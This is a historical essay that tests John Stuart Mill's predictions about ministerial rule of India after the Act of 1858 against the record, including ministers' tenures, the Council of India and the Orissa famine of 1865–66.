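# John Stuart Mill's predictions about Crown rule in India, tested against the record after 1858

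## What changed in the government of India in 1858?

In 1858 the British Parliament ended the East India Company's rule in India and replaced it with a cabinet minister, the Secretary of State for India. The Company had begun in 1600 as an association of London merchants trading with Asia. Over the next two and a half centuries it took over much of the subcontinent, governed that territory through its own officials and armies, and managed the remaining Indian princes by treaty. The Secretary of State held the Company's powers, in one form or another, until independence in 1947. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and one of the Company's most senior officials, fought the change and predicted that it would hand India to ministers who held office briefly and knew little about the country.

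### The double government

From 1784 the Company shared the government of India with the Board of Control, a British government department in London under a President. Critics called this arrangement the "double government". The Company acted through its Court of Directors, also in London, a board of twenty-four men (eighteen by 1858), most of them elected by the larger shareholders. The directors drafted the instructions to India, known as despatches, and the President approved, altered or refused them. The Governor-General in Calcutta and the governors of Madras and Bombay, each with a small council, carried out the instructions.

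*Mill on India* (Moir, 1990) describes how a despatch was drafted and approved, using evidence that the Company's Secretary gave to a parliamentary committee in 1852. When a letter arrived from India with earlier papers on the subject, a Company official drafted a reply on instructions from the Chairman and Deputy Chairman. The draft went informally to the President of the Board, and the two Chairmen accepted or rejected any changes he made. A committee of directors then had about a week to consider it. The full Court usually took another week, during which any director who disagreed could record his dissent. After that, the draft went officially to the Board, which by law had two months to approve or alter it and had to give reasons for any alteration. The directors could protest, but the Board's decision was final. The Secretary told the parliamentary committee that, despite these steps,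 answers often reached India within six months of the question.

Formally, then, the minister decided everything, but it is harder to say how often he did so in practice. Mill told a House of Lords committee in 1852 that the Board changed the substance of fewer than one draft in a hundred, though he admitted that the Chairmen seldom sent up a draft they knew the President would dislike. Moir spot-checked the archive and found that the Board had altered most of Mill's own drafts on relations with the Indian states, though only slightly. By the 1850s the directors had little say in war, peace and diplomacy. The Board wrote the secret orders on these matters, and a committee of three directors passed them on.

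Distance limited what both bodies could do from London. Mill told the Lords that London could cancel an improper appointment or redress an individual's grievance, but could reverse very few acts of the government in India once officials there had carried them out. It could usefully criticise those acts and lay down principles for the next occasion. London had more say over slower business, such as land revenue, courts and schools, where the government in India could consult it before acting.

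By this time the Company no longer traded. Parliament had taken away its monopoly of the Indian trade in 1813 and the rest of its commerce in 1833. Its shareholders still drew a dividend, funded by Indian taxpayers, but the Company was now an administrator working under a minister, the President of the Board. A gazetteer of 1856, excerpted on The Victorian Web, described him as a cabinet member who was already, "under another name, Secretary of State for India". Parliament had also made the Company's role less secure. Earlier charters had renewed its powers for a fixed term of years, but the Charter Act of 1853 left it in charge of India in trust for the Crown, and only until Parliament decided otherwise.

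### Rebellion and Palmerston's case

Parliament ended the East India Company's rule because of a rebellion. In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. Their immediate grievance was a new rifle cartridge, which they believed was greased with animal fat that would defile both Hindus and Muslims. The mutiny spread across northern India and drew in dispossessed landholders, aggrieved chiefs and villagers who resented taxation. In Oudh, which the Company had annexed the year before, it grew into a general revolt. British forces, with help from several Indian princes, had broken the main resistance by the middle of 1858. Politicians of all parties in London blamed the Company, and by the end of 1857 the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, was preparing a bill to remove it.

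Palmerston based his argument on the structure of India's government, not on the rebellion. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the Commons on 12 February 1858 that he accused the Company of no "delinquency" and thought it had done India much good. But in the British system, he said, whoever administers must answer to Parliament, to public opinion and to the Crown, whereas the directors, who did the main work of governing India, answered to holders of India stock. Many of these stockholders, he said, knew nothing about India beyond which army posting a candidate had promised them in return for a vote. The directors could also recall a Governor-General by themselves and so break off any policy he had begun. Palmerston saw only "a conflict of responsibility" between the directors, the Board and the Governor-General.

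Palmerston gave two illustrations. He imagined twenty gentlemen who generally agreed, ten seated at the east end of London and ten in Westminster. Faced with a hard question, the two groups would probably reach different answers, then settle on a middle course that neither believed in. He said despatches were produced the same way, as they travelled between the Company's office in the City and the Board's in Westminster. His other illustration came from the rebellion. Members of Parliament were criticising the government over the hiring of ships to carry troops to India, and Palmerston guessed that most of them thought the government had hired the ships, when the Company had.

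In a petition that its supporters presented to the Commons three days earlier, also in Hansard, the Company pointed out that the minister already had the "deciding voice" in Indian affairs and could require it to deal with any matter he chose. The Company argued that if the home government had failed, the minister had a decisive share in the failure, and it made little sense to abolish the junior partner and give everything to the senior one. The petition was legally right about despatches, but this did not settle the argument, as Palmerston's ships show. The minister could overrule the Company without having a duty to manage. Where the Company managed and he could only object, each could plausibly refer critics to the other, and Palmerston wanted one person whom Parliament could blame.

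He also claimed, in an argument more typical of its time, that Indian princes would respect a Queen more than a company of merchants, so the transfer would be worth "a large reinforcement of troops". But he played down the change within India, saying that nothing there would alter except the signatures on the next despatch.

### Three bills and an Act

On 18 February the Commons voted by a large majority to let Palmerston introduce his bill. It would have placed India under a President with the rank of a Secretary of State and a council of eight men with Indian experience, whom the Crown would appoint for eight-year terms. Within days Palmerston lost office over an unrelated issue. Lord Derby's Conservatives, who took office next, had mostly opposed legislating during the rebellion, but they felt bound by the vote.

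The government's own bill, which Benjamin Disraeli introduced on 26 March, was much odder. According to Hansard, the council would have eighteen members. The Crown would name nine, each to represent a particular service or region. About 5,000 people with Indian careers or investments would elect four more. The parliamentary voters of London, Manchester, Liverpool, Glasgow and Belfast would elect the last five, one for each city, on the ground that British industry had a large interest in developing India's resources. The scheme met with ridicule, and the government dropped it. Disraeli replaced it with a series of resolutions that the House could debate one at a time. He still defended a strong council. In Hansard's *House Of Commons* report for 26 April, he argues that no English statesman, "suddenly and perhaps unexpectedly appointed", could know enough about India to do without one.

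The third bill grew out of those resolutions, and Lord Stanley, by then President of the Board of Control, brought it before the Commons in June. His speech of 24 June, in Hansard's *The Government of India (No. 3) Bill*, summed up its principle as a responsible minister assisted by a council. Stanley had considered letting investors in Indian railways elect some of the councillors, but decided against it because he feared they would expect their members to favour particular railways over works that would benefit only Indians. Instead, the outgoing directors would choose seven of the fifteen councillors and the Crown eight. This version became law on 2 August 1858 and took effect thirty days later. A royal proclamation announced the change in India on 1 November.

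### The chain of command after 1858

The UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* abolished the Board of Control and ended the directors' part in governing. It gave the powers of both to the Secretary of State, who had to sign every order sent to India. The staffs of the two offices merged to form his department, the India Office. He answered to Parliament, like any minister, and the Act required him to send it the Indian accounts every year, with a statement of India's "moral and material progress". If he ordered the army in India to begin hostilities, he normally had to tell both Houses within three months. His salary came out of Indian revenues.

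The Governor-General, now usually called the Viceroy, ranked below the Secretary of State and above the provincial governments. He had an Executive Council in India. The Council of India, despite its name, sat in London and had no authority over the Viceroy except through the Secretary of State. Most of its fifteen members had to have lived or served in India for at least ten years, and none could sit in Parliament. The Secretary of State presided over the Council and could overrule it on most questions. The main exception was the spending of Indian revenue.

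| | Double government, 1784–1858 | After the Act of 1858 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares despatches in London | Court of Directors and its staff | Council of India and India Office, under the minister's direction |
| Has the final decision in London | President of the Board of Control | Secretary of State for India |
| Appoints the Governor-General | Court of Directors, with the Crown's approval | The Crown |
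| Answers to Parliament | The President, for a business he only partly ran | The Secretary of State, for all of it |
| Governs in India | Governor-General and his council | Viceroy and his Executive Council |

The two columns describe similar arrangements, as people at the time noticed. Before and after the Act, a minister worked with a board of men experienced in Indian affairs, and the old board picked seven members of the new one. But the directors had been a separate body with its own staff, its own electors and the right to write the first draft of dispatches to India, while the new councillors worked inside the minister's department, under his direction. Mill cared more about this difference than about anything else in the Act.

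### John Stuart Mill, witness and advocate

Few people in Britain can have known more than Mill about how London governed India. He joined the Company in May 1823, at seventeen, as a junior clerk in the office that drafted its despatches, and stayed thirty-five years. His father, James Mill, who had written a well-known history of British India, already held a senior post there and secured the job for him. By Moir's count, Mill drafted 1,713 despatches. He wrote them all in London, and the great majority concerned relations with the Indian princely states and the frontier regions. In 1856 he became Examiner of Indian Correspondence, the head of the drafting office and the second-ranking official at the Company's headquarters, on £2,000 a year.

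Mill was also the Company's chief advocate. He gave evidence on its behalf in 1852, and two years later the directors raised his salary by £200, apparently in thanks. By the end of 1857 they knew that Palmerston meant to abolish the Company, and they had evidently already set Mill to work on a defence. On 31 December they asked Palmerston for details of the bill. He refused on 18 January, and by 20 January the directors and shareholders had approved Mill's draft petition without having seen the bill. The petition reached the Commons on 9 February 1858 and the Lords two days later. Mill then wrote most of a long memorandum on the Company's achievements, as well as a report to the shareholders attacking the first two bills. He also wrote five pamphlets to sway opinion during the debates. These were published anonymously, so readers had no way of knowing that the Company employed their author.

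Money probably explains little of Mill's defence of the old system. He retired on a pension of £1,500, three quarters of his salary, and the directors gave him a parting present of 500 guineas. He turned down a seat on the new Council of India, which paid £1,200 a year. His work is a likelier source of bias, because he had spent his whole adult life in a system where officials like him drafted policy and ministers seldom changed much of it. That experience makes him an excellent source on how the old system worked, but his prediction that the new one would work worse came from someone who had opposed the change and lost.

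Mill did not think he had lost completely. His side had pressed for a strong and independent council and got much of what it wanted, including, at the last moment, the Council's vote on spending. In July 1858 he wrote to a friend that the Company's attackers felt "much more beaten than we do". He still thought the change was "much for the worse".

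## What exactly did Mill predict?

Mill aimed his warnings at several different plans. He made most of these warnings in *The Petition of the East-India Company*, before the Company had seen any bill, and added to them in his report to the shareholders and his pamphlets. In June 1858 he also drafted the Company's letter on the third bill, which passed. He returned to the subject in 1861, more than two years after the Act passed, in a book chapter on how a free country should govern a dependency.

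These writings contain six forecasts:

1. Ministers would be ignorant of India and gone within two or three years.
2. A council without independence and the right to draft policy would screen the minister from blame and would not restrain him.
3. Parliament would mostly ignore India, and when it did act it would side with whoever had its ear.
4. English settlers and commercial interests would win against Indians.
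5. Party advantage would decide Indian questions and appointments.
6. India and England would both pay a severe penalty.

Mill never listed his predictions this way, and some are much easier to check than others. We can check most of the first prediction against names and dates. The sixth is so vague that it may be impossible to check.

### Answering to the wrong people

Most of Mill's forecasts follow from his argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, while responsibility to somebody else is "as likely to produce evil as good". British voters feel the effects when a minister runs Britain badly, but they would not feel the effects of a bad land settlement in Madras, and most of them would never hear of it.

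This was Mill's answer to Palmerston, who wanted one person Parliament could blame for India. Mill thought the blame would do no good. In *Observations on the Proposed Council of India*, one of the anonymous pamphlets, he wrote that a minister's responsibility meant "liability to a debate in the House of Commons". The easiest way to avoid a debate is to give in to whoever threatens to start one. The results might take years to appear, and by then the minister would have left and nobody would remember who had caused them. Mill allowed only that Parliament did some good by forcing the government to defend itself in public, since one or two well-informed people might be listening.

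Applied consistently, the principle supports Indian self-government, but Mill did not accept that conclusion. He wrote in 1858 of "150 millions of Asiatics, who cannot be trusted to govern themselves". He therefore needed a second-best safeguard, and chose what he called an intermediate body, a permanent group of experts who administer while ministers supervise. He pointed out that Britain already had many such bodies: the Bank of England managed the currency, a corporation called Trinity House ran the lighthouses, and local boards of guardians looked after the poor.

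The comparison is weaker than Mill suggested, because guardians lived among the people who paid for poor relief, whereas the Company's directors answered to shareholders in Britain, who were also "somebody else". Mill replied that every option was imperfect, but that a body like the Company at least had no other country to govern, no seats in Parliament to protect and, by the 1850s, little left to gain from governing badly. He also thought very highly of the Company's record.

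### Ministers and their council

Mill based Forecast 1 on how prime ministers fill a cabinet. They choose men for their standing in Parliament, which comes from rank or from skill in debate, usually on subjects other than India. The minister for India then loses his post because of party politics at about the time he has learned the job. In another pamphlet, Mill described him as "usually altogether ignorant" of India at first and "changed every two or three years".

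According to Hansard, Earl Grey, who presented the Company's petition to the Lords, said that Presidents of the Board of Control had held office for two and a half years on average. (He credited the figure to the petition, which does not contain it.) On that record Mill's forecast of short-lived ministers looks safe, since nobody was proposing to keep them in office longer. But it also means that such ministers had supervised India throughout the double government, the system Mill was defending. He feared that the same kind of minister would now govern without a lasting body to draft policy for him.

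An average ministerial tenure of two or three years after 1858 would confirm Mill's forecast without showing that anything had become worse. More useful tests are whether ministers came to the job with any experience of India and whether policy changed direction each time a new one arrived. Long tenures would count against Mill, and so would steady policy despite frequent changes of minister.

Mill put forecast 2 most memorably in the petition, where he wrote that any body attached to the minister "which is not a check, will be a screen". He thought councillors who owed their seats to the minister, and hoped he would reappoint them, would not risk annoying him. He was just as worried that the council would respond only after the minister had decided. He argued that people think harder when they have to propose something than when they only have to agree to it. Comments that would seem helpful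 before a decision would look like opposition afterwards, and a council whose only job was to find fault would soon stop doing it. If the office staff also answered to the minister alone, he and they would settle everything important between them.

The minister could still use such a council of distinguished old India hands to deflect blame, whether or not it had shaped the decision. His clerks could not protect him in this way, because the public did not know their names or their advice. Mill therefore wanted most of the councillors to hold their seats independently of the minister. He wanted the council to write the first drafts, control the staff, and be about as large as the Court of Directors. He also wanted any minister who overruled it to have to record his reasons.

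To test this, one would look for drafts that ministers changed or dropped because the council objected, and for ministers who defended a decision in Parliament by citing a council that had little to do with it. A shortage of recorded objections would not settle the question, because councillors might have stayed quiet either because the minister had already met their concerns or because they had given up. The same doubt applies to Mill's evidence that the Board of Control rarely changed the Company's drafts.

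### Parliament and the people who could reach it

In forecast 3, Mill expected Parliament to remain "indifferent and inattentive" to India and its rare interventions to go wrong. He argued that parliamentary control had failed to prevent bad government in the colonies, and that Britain had lost the American colonies under that control. The colonists were English and could easily make their grievances known, whereas Indians had much less chance of a hearing.

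Mill expected the English public's good intentions to do little to help India. In 1861 he conceded that the public responded readily to appeals for justice, but he thought the wrong Indians would make them. A deposed ruler or landholders who wanted to pay less to the state could find advocates in London, while "the silent myriads" under them could not. He also cited the many people in England who wanted government schools in India to teach the Bible to any pupil who chose it, or whose parents did. This seemed fair to them, but Mill thought Indian parents would see it as the start of forced conversion.

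Attendance and hours of debate would show how much attention Parliament paid to India. Testing the second half of the prediction requires checking, case by case, who raised an issue and who gained from the result. An intervention that helped Indians who had no influential friends would count against Mill, especially if officials in India had resisted it.

Mill's reason for forecast 4 was that English settlers in India had newspapers and friends at home and spoke the same language as the voters. He thought the government in India treated Indians better than the settlers did. He saw the same pattern in French Algeria and in Spanish America, where the Spanish government had tried, without much success, to protect the native population. He doubted that government would have tried if it had answered to Spanish public opinion. When settlers attacked a protection for Indians, he expected ministers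 to find it "less troublesome" to give way than to defend it.

Mill worried mainly about settlers and said less about business interests in Britain, but he did warn of "rich individuals and societies representing class interests" with agents in Parliament. The Company's directors, in words he drafted, also expressed "amazement" at Disraeli's plan to let voters in five commercial cities choose councillors for India. Mill's argument easily covers manufacturers who wanted to sell to India. Confirming it, though, requires evidence that a minister gave way to the English, not just that a policy suited them. A minister who sincerely believed that a measure was good for India, even if he was wrong, would not be an example of what Mill was describing.

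Mill had two concerns under forecast 5. One was that the Opposition would use Indian questions to hurt the government. Hansard records Grey making this argument with an example from Ceylon, then a Crown colony. After a rebellion there, the governor, Lord Torrington, allowed eighteen rebels to be executed. Critics in Parliament and the press called him a monster of cruelty, and Grey said they did so to damage the government he served. Grey was not neutral, because he had been the minister responsible for Ceylon at the time. His example also shows how hard the forecast is to test, because someone with no party motive might have wanted Parliament to ask about the executions.

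Mill's other concern was that ministers would use Indian posts to reward supporters and quieten opponents. He argued that the directors could appoint on merit because they had no votes in Parliament to buy, though Palmerston's complaint about army postings promised for votes suggests that the old system had some corruption too. Mill made an exception for the Viceroy, whom he thought the government should choose from outside the Indian service for his general ability, so a politician as Viceroy is no evidence for forecast 5. Better evidence would come from promotions lower down, votes on India that split by party, and policies that changed whenever the government did. The forecast was wrong if the two parties mostly continued each other's policies.

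### A penalty for both countries

Forecast 6 comes from the 1861 chapter, where Mill feared that "both India and England will pay a severe penalty" for abolishing the Company. He did not say what the penalty would be. He presumably meant that India would suffer the bad government described in the other five forecasts, and he seems to have meant that England would lose India. If ministers thought they could fill Indian posts for their own convenience, he wrote, that would be "the beginning of the decline and fall of our empire there". He also imagined a future, two or three generations on, in which nothing remained of British power in India except the theory of government that the Company had suggested.

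Independence came in 1947, 86 years later, which fits the timing well enough, but this is weak evidence because Britain might have lost India just as soon, or sooner, under the Company. To confirm the forecast, one would need to find serious harm that rule by ministers caused and a lasting expert body would probably have avoided.

Mill gave a more precise warning in the petition: if Indians came to believe that the British meant to interfere with their religion, there would probably be "a general rising throughout India". No such rising followed, but his condition was never really met, because the royal proclamation of November 1858 disclaimed any wish to impose Christianity on Indians.

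### The Oudh despatch

Mill thought he had his first proof before the Act passed. In March 1858 Lord Canning, the Governor-General, was preparing to confiscate most of the land in Oudh, the centre of the revolt. A draft of his proclamation reached London on 12 April, according to Hansard. Lord Ellenborough, the President of the Board of Control, answered on 19 April with a despatch condemning the policy. He sent it through the secret committee of three directors, so the full Court never discussed it, but it became public within three weeks.

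The Spectator's *Postscript* of 8 May reported Earl Granville's complaint in the Lords that the government had rebuked Canning through the Secret Committee and then published the rebuke. Two days later, according to Hansard, Ellenborough explained that the Commons had received the whole text by accident, while the Lords had received only part. By 13 May he had resigned. Lord Shaftesbury still moved resolutions in the Lords, and The Spectator reported his view that the whole cabinet was responsible for the publication. Ministers used a procedural motion to avoid the resolutions. The Commons debated a censure motion over several nights and then dropped it without a vote.

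In *The Moral of the India Debate*, Mill drew one lesson about ministers and one about Parliament. He agreed with Ellenborough about confiscation but complained that Ellenborough had ignored Canning's hard-earned reputation for mercy and had stopped a policy halfway, losing whatever good it might have done without gaining the benefits of a different one. A few days later the directors, who knew nothing of the despatch, wrote their own instructions on the Oudh rebels, which Mill said contained the same humane principles without the insults. When the directors learned of the despatch, they also passed a vote of confidence in Canning's intentions.

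Mill said Parliament had held the minister to account only because the government happened to lack a majority, which he called "the one case in a thousand". He estimated that half the debate was about whether Lord Derby should stay in office. The most damage came from publishing the despatch, which happened because a member of the Commons had asked for it.

The case supports Mill better on Parliament than on ministers. In Hansard's text of the censure motion, the House "abstains from expressing an opinion" on the proclamation. Members spent days debating the government's treatment of Canning but would not say whether the landholders of Oudh should lose their land, which is very close to what Mill predicted.

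But Ellenborough wrote the despatch under the double government, and the secret route he used was part of that system. He was also a former Governor-General who knew India far better than most ministers would, so his case does not support forecast 1. Mill answered that one man's knowledge of India can be dangerous if nobody corrects it. Ellenborough also lost his job less than four weeks after writing the despatch. A punishment that quick might make the next minister more careful, even if the people who imposed it were mostly thinking about British politics.

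### The letter of 23 June

By June the Company had accepted that it would lose, and Mill's tone changed. On 23 June the Chairman and Deputy Chairman sent a letter drafted by Mill to Lord Stanley, who had replaced Ellenborough, about the third bill. In it Mill welcomed the plan for a council whose members did not depend on the minister for their places, and wrote that this went a long way towards giving India "a good organ of government". But he objected that the bill gave the council too little to do, and asked for a series of changes.

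| The Company's request, 23 June 1858 | The Act, 2 August 1858 |
|---|---|
| Ten years in India for at least two thirds of the fifteen councillors | Nine of the fifteen |
| Some councillors in Parliament | None |
| Regular meetings | At least one a week |
| Discussion of all ordinary business in Council | Discussion, or seven days for members to read an order and record objections |
| A say over senior staff | The minister appoints "in Council", where he can overrule the members |
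| No secret orders without the Council's advice | Secret orders still allowed |
| A veto on spending | Granted |
| Councils in India that the Viceroy and governors do not choose themselves | London appoints nearly all members, with the agreement of a majority of the Council |

Moir finds it somewhat surprising that the government agreed to the new clauses on revenue after the letter arrived. But Palmerston's bill had included a similar veto, and Mill politely suggested that Stanley had left it out by mistake. The provisions for weekly meetings and for appointments to the councils in India also differ from those in the bill Mill criticised, so the Company may have won more than the veto in those last weeks. But the UK Parliament kept the secret route for orders on the same kinds of business as before, although Mill had blamed it for some of the "greatest calamities" in British Indian history.

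### Which forecasts still applied to the Act?

The late changes affected forecast 2 most. Under the Act as passed, only an address from both Houses of Parliament could remove a councillor, so no minister could threaten councillors with dismissal. The directors had chosen seven of the fifteen members, and the Council itself would fill vacancies among those seven. Mill had wanted a majority whom the minister did not appoint. If a majority of the Council recorded its opposition to an order, the minister had to record his reasons for going ahead.

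The Act gave the minister the right to write the first draft as well as the final say. Except on spending and some appointments, he could decide before showing the Council. Mill had argued in the petition that a minister who had the first word as well as the last "has all the powers which are of any practical moment". Mill's original forecast was about councils with neither independence nor initiative. The new Council had a good deal of independence but almost no initiative, and he had not clearly said what would happen in that case.

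The Act also weakened the part of forecast 5 about appointments. Examinations would still decide who entered the civil service, as they had since a reform in the Company's last years, and the minister controlled only two of every seventeen ordinary nominations for army cadets. Mill approved of the examinations but thought they could not stop favouritism in later promotions. The Act did nothing to stop the parties from fighting over Indian policy.

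Forecast 4 still applied, except on spending. An English interest that wanted to spend Indian revenue would now have to win over a majority of the Council as well as the minister, but it might need only the minister to change a law or lower the duty on its goods. Forecast 3 applied in full, and if anything the Act made it a little more likely to come true, because councillors who knew India could not sit in the Commons and explain it.

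Forecast 6 is the least conditional, because Mill had the finished Act to judge by when he wrote of a severe penalty in 1861. It is also odd, given what he had said earlier. In July 1858 he had told his friend Henry Chapman, in a letter that Moir quotes, that his side had won "nearly all the principles which we contended for", but three years later he discussed the government of India without mentioning the Council, as if a cabinet minister ruled alone. He did not explain the omission. He may have decided that the Council was useless, or he may have been simplifying for general readers.

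Forecast 1 needs no such allowances, because neither the bills nor the Act changed how prime ministers chose the minister for India or how long he was likely to stay.

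## Were the ministers ignorant of India, and how long did they stay?

Between August 1858 and August 1947, 27 men served as Secretary of State for India. Three of them returned to the office after leaving it, one of them twice, which makes 31 tenures. The mean tenure was 2.9 years and the median was 2.2 years. Mill correctly predicted that the minister would change every two or three years, but Presidents of the Board of Control had changed at least as often under the system he defended.

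### Turnover before and after 1858

These figures count unbroken service as one tenure, even if the prime minister changed, and a return to office as a new one. They ignore the eleven weeks in 1911 when Lord Morley stood in for Lord Crewe. Counting that interruption would give 33 tenures and a mean of 2.7 years. The figures for the Presidents use the appointment dates in *Appendix 1* of Carson (2012).

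| | Tenures | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents, 1784–1858 | 28 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Presidents, last thirty years (from September 1828) | 14 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Secretaries of State, 1858–1947 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Secretaries of State, 1858–1886 | 12 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Secretaries of State, 1886–1947 | 19 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Henry Dundas, who dominated the Board for more than sixteen years from 1784, raises the first mean. Two other men formally held the presidency until 1793, and listing them separately would change the mean to 2.5 years and the median to 2.2. On either count, turnover stayed about the same for a generation after 1858 and then slowed slightly.

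Tenures varied widely around the average. Eight of the 31 lasted less than a year, but ten lasted more than four years, and those ten cover about three fifths of the period. Lord George Hamilton stayed for over eight years. The office changed hands three times between June 1885 and August 1886. About 31% of the time, the minister in charge was in the first year of a tenure, compared with about 33% in the last thirty years of the Board.

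### What they knew when they arrived

Mill also expected the new minister to be "usually altogether ignorant" of India. Seven of the 27 ministers had already dealt with India in the London government. Stanley and Wood had been Presidents of the Board, though Stanley only for two months, and de Grey, Kimberley, Hamilton, Montagu and Listowel had been under-secretaries, the junior ministers of the India Office. An eighth, Lord Zetland, had governed Bengal. Including those of men who returned to the post, 12 of the 31 tenures began with a minister who had official experience of Indian business.

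Some of the others had studied the country from a distance. Before becoming Secretary of State in 1868, Argyll had written *India under Lord Dalhousie*, about the Governor-General who held office just before the rebellion. So Mill's "usually" is accurate, but "altogether" is too strong. The Presidents had not been much better prepared. Of the 22 men on Carson's list, Lord Buckinghamshire had governed Madras before his appointment, and Lord Ellenborough had been Governor-General before his last, three-month term.

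Hardly any Secretary of State for India visited the country while in office. Edwin Montagu was the first, in late 1917, 59 years after the office was created. He stayed until the following spring, touring the country and negotiating with the Viceroy over the first steps towards self-government. Lord Pethick-Lawrence went in 1946 with the cabinet's mission on independence.

### Charles Wood, 1859 to 1866

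Sir Charles Wood is the strongest counterexample to Mill's forecast. He had run the Board of Control for over two years, was responsible for the Charter Act of 1853, and sent out a major despatch on Indian education in 1854. He then held the new office for six years and eight months. *The Mutiny*, a British history of the government of India written between the world wars, credits him with much of the success of the reconstruction after the rebellion. The book is generous to British officials, but Wood's India Office did reorganise the finances, set up new High Courts, extend the railways, codify law, merge the Company's European regiments with the Queen's, and settle how many British troops India needed.

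One episode gives an idea of how he worked. Lord Canning, the first Viceroy, disliked discussing business with a council that decided by majority vote, and asked for power to govern alone with the help of secretaries of his choice. Stanley was inclined to agree, as was a committee of the Council of India. Wood took over in June 1859 and appointed another committee, most of whose members also accepted the idea. But Henry Prinsep, one of the dissenters, warned that it went far towards "unmitigated bureaucratic despotism", and the confidential reports met strong criticism in India. Canning gradually changed his mind as abler colleagues joined him. The Indian Councils Act of 1861 kept the Viceroy's council and allowed him to divide the work among its members.

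A minister who expected to be gone in a year might well have signed the plan he inherited. Wood was in office long enough to receive objections from Calcutta and act on them, the kind of slow correction Mill valued in the old system. But his last winter in office is evidence that he did not know what was happening in every Indian province.

### Orissa, 1865–66

Orissa, a coastal province south-west of Calcutta with about three million people, depended on its autumn rice crop. The rains failed in September 1865. The Spectator's article *The Famine in Orissa*, based on the official inquiry's report, describes what happened to the warnings.

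In October Barlow, the official in charge of the Puri district, reported that the crop was less than an eighth of the average and asked for relief from the land revenue. The Board of Revenue in Calcutta, which managed Bengal's taxes, refused. It ordered its officers not to interfere with the grain trade and to rely mainly on local private charity if famine came. It also objected to Barlow's inquiries into how much of the crop landholders had lost, in case the inquiries raised hopes of a reduction. At the end of January 1866 Barlow's superior, a commissioner named Ravenshaw who was new to the province, telegraphed for permission to buy rice. The Board replied that rice would reach Puri if the market favoured it.

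Sir Cecil Beadon, the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal, later denied having seen that telegram. He toured Orissa in February and reported no famine. Hansard's report of the 1867 Commons debate, *Motion for an Address*, records that the Viceroy, Sir John Lawrence, had been inclined to import rice but gave way to Beadon and his own council. From the end of February, rough seas made it increasingly hard to land supplies. By late May the garrison itself was close to starving, and rice did not reach the interior in adequate quantities until September.

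Three ministers held the India post in London during these months. Wood left on 16 February, two weeks after the refusal to import rice. Lord de Grey served for four months, and Lord Cranborne, the future prime minister Lord Salisbury, took over on 6 July. Mill had warned of this kind of turnover, but the decisions that doomed Orissa came in the winter, when Wood, the most experienced minister of the century, was still in office. By July there was little that anyone in London could do.

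It is less clear what London knew in the winter. Engineers building irrigation works in Orissa were writing home in December that they feared famine. Henry Seymour, the MP who opened the 1867 debate, said that the home government had also seen and approved the Board of Revenue's rules. He gave no date, and none of the ministers who spoke after him responded to this claim. If he was right, London approved the rules without finding out whether they suited the province, perhaps before it knew there was an emergency.

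The official record is much later. The British Library's India Office file *Distress prevailing in Orissa and some of the Districts of Bengal* contains a letter from India dated 16 June 1866 and a reply from London dated 16 August. A second file there has four more letters from India, the last dated 9 August, and a London despatch of 9 October. According to Hansard, Cranborne told the Commons on 26 July, before the August reply, that he could not yet give an exact account, but he assured members that the government's activity was "fully equal to the lamentable emergency". Deaths were still rising, and Seymour placed the worst of the famine in the second week of August.

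People in London found the truth hard to accept. In October a telegram reported that half the population of Orissa had died, and The Spectator's *The Catastrophe in Bengal* said it "must be a lie". The telegram's figure was too high. Ravenshaw estimated the dead at a quarter of the population, or about 750,000, and Beadon at a fifth. The inquiry could not say that Ravenshaw's estimate was too high. The BBC's *How British let one million Indians die in famine* (2016) puts the toll for all of eastern India at more than a million.

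Cranborne did two useful things. According to newspapers, when Lawrence asked for a charitable appeal in the City of London, Cranborne telegraphed back telling him to spend India's own revenue on relief. Cranborne also ordered the inquiry, which The Spectator thought the government of India would never have held on its own. He left office in March 1867, before the inquiry reported.

In the 1867 debate he said very little about his own part. He spoke of officials who had walked "in a dream" while Indians, merchants and missionaries around them expected a famine. He blamed Beadon most, and claimed that several hundred thousand people would have lived if the Viceroy had not had a council to talk him out of importing rice. According to another member, he had told the House in February that his department received only the most meagre reports. That is a fair excuse for not knowing, but it does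 not explain why he had assured the Commons that relief was adequate, an assurance he did not mention in the debate. His successor, Sir Stafford Northcote, called the famine "a monument of our failure".

The debate was awkward for Mill, who was then member for Westminster. Bengal officials had justified their inaction with a passage from his writings on political economy, which says that a government usually makes a great mistake by buying food from a distance. They left out the sentence before it, which approves of such purchases where private traders are unlikely to make them. Mill called out "Hear, hear!" when Seymour pointed this out. Cranborne said that officials in Bengal had used Mill's authority "for starving some 750,000 persons".

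Mill's larger difficulty is that these were the experts he trusted. Beadon had spent more than thirty years in India, and Lawrence had one of the highest reputations of any official there. The Spectator concluded that no length of service could justify choosing a governor "trained only in India". In November 1866 it had compared Beadon unfavourably with Lord Napier, the governor of Madras, whom Indian officials looked down on as an "ignorant English Peer". That comparison is a little unfair, because Madras suffered less severely. Still, residents of Orissa and a few junior officials had accurate knowledge of the region in 1865, but it did not get past Calcutta. A better-read Secretary of State would not have solved that problem unless he had sought reports from outside the official chain.

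### Who supplied the missing knowledge

New ministers inherited experienced officials. When Stanley set up the India Office, he brought in the Board of Control's two secretaries as its first under-secretaries, one parliamentary and one permanent. The permanent officials stayed when he resigned. Under a busy or uninterested minister, they could do more than advise. Lord Ripon, Viceroy in the early 1880s, complained that interference from London was growing. He blamed the "subordinates" of Lord Hartington, who he thought was overworked with other business. Ripon was not a neutral witness, but his complaint fits Mill's prediction that clerks would settle much of the work.

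The Viceroy was the other main source, and ministers relied heavily on private letters to and from him. Cranborne, who had become Lord Salisbury by his second term in the 1870s, wanted both initiative in India and responsibility in London, and thought that only private correspondence could reconcile them. Lord Northbrook, his first Viceroy, accepted that he was the minister's subordinate but refused to go as far as Salisbury wanted, because Parliament had given rights to the Viceroy's council as well as to the Viceroy. Private letters helped a minister learn quickly, but he learned mostly what one man in India chose to tell him. Orissa had exposed the same weakness one level lower in the government.

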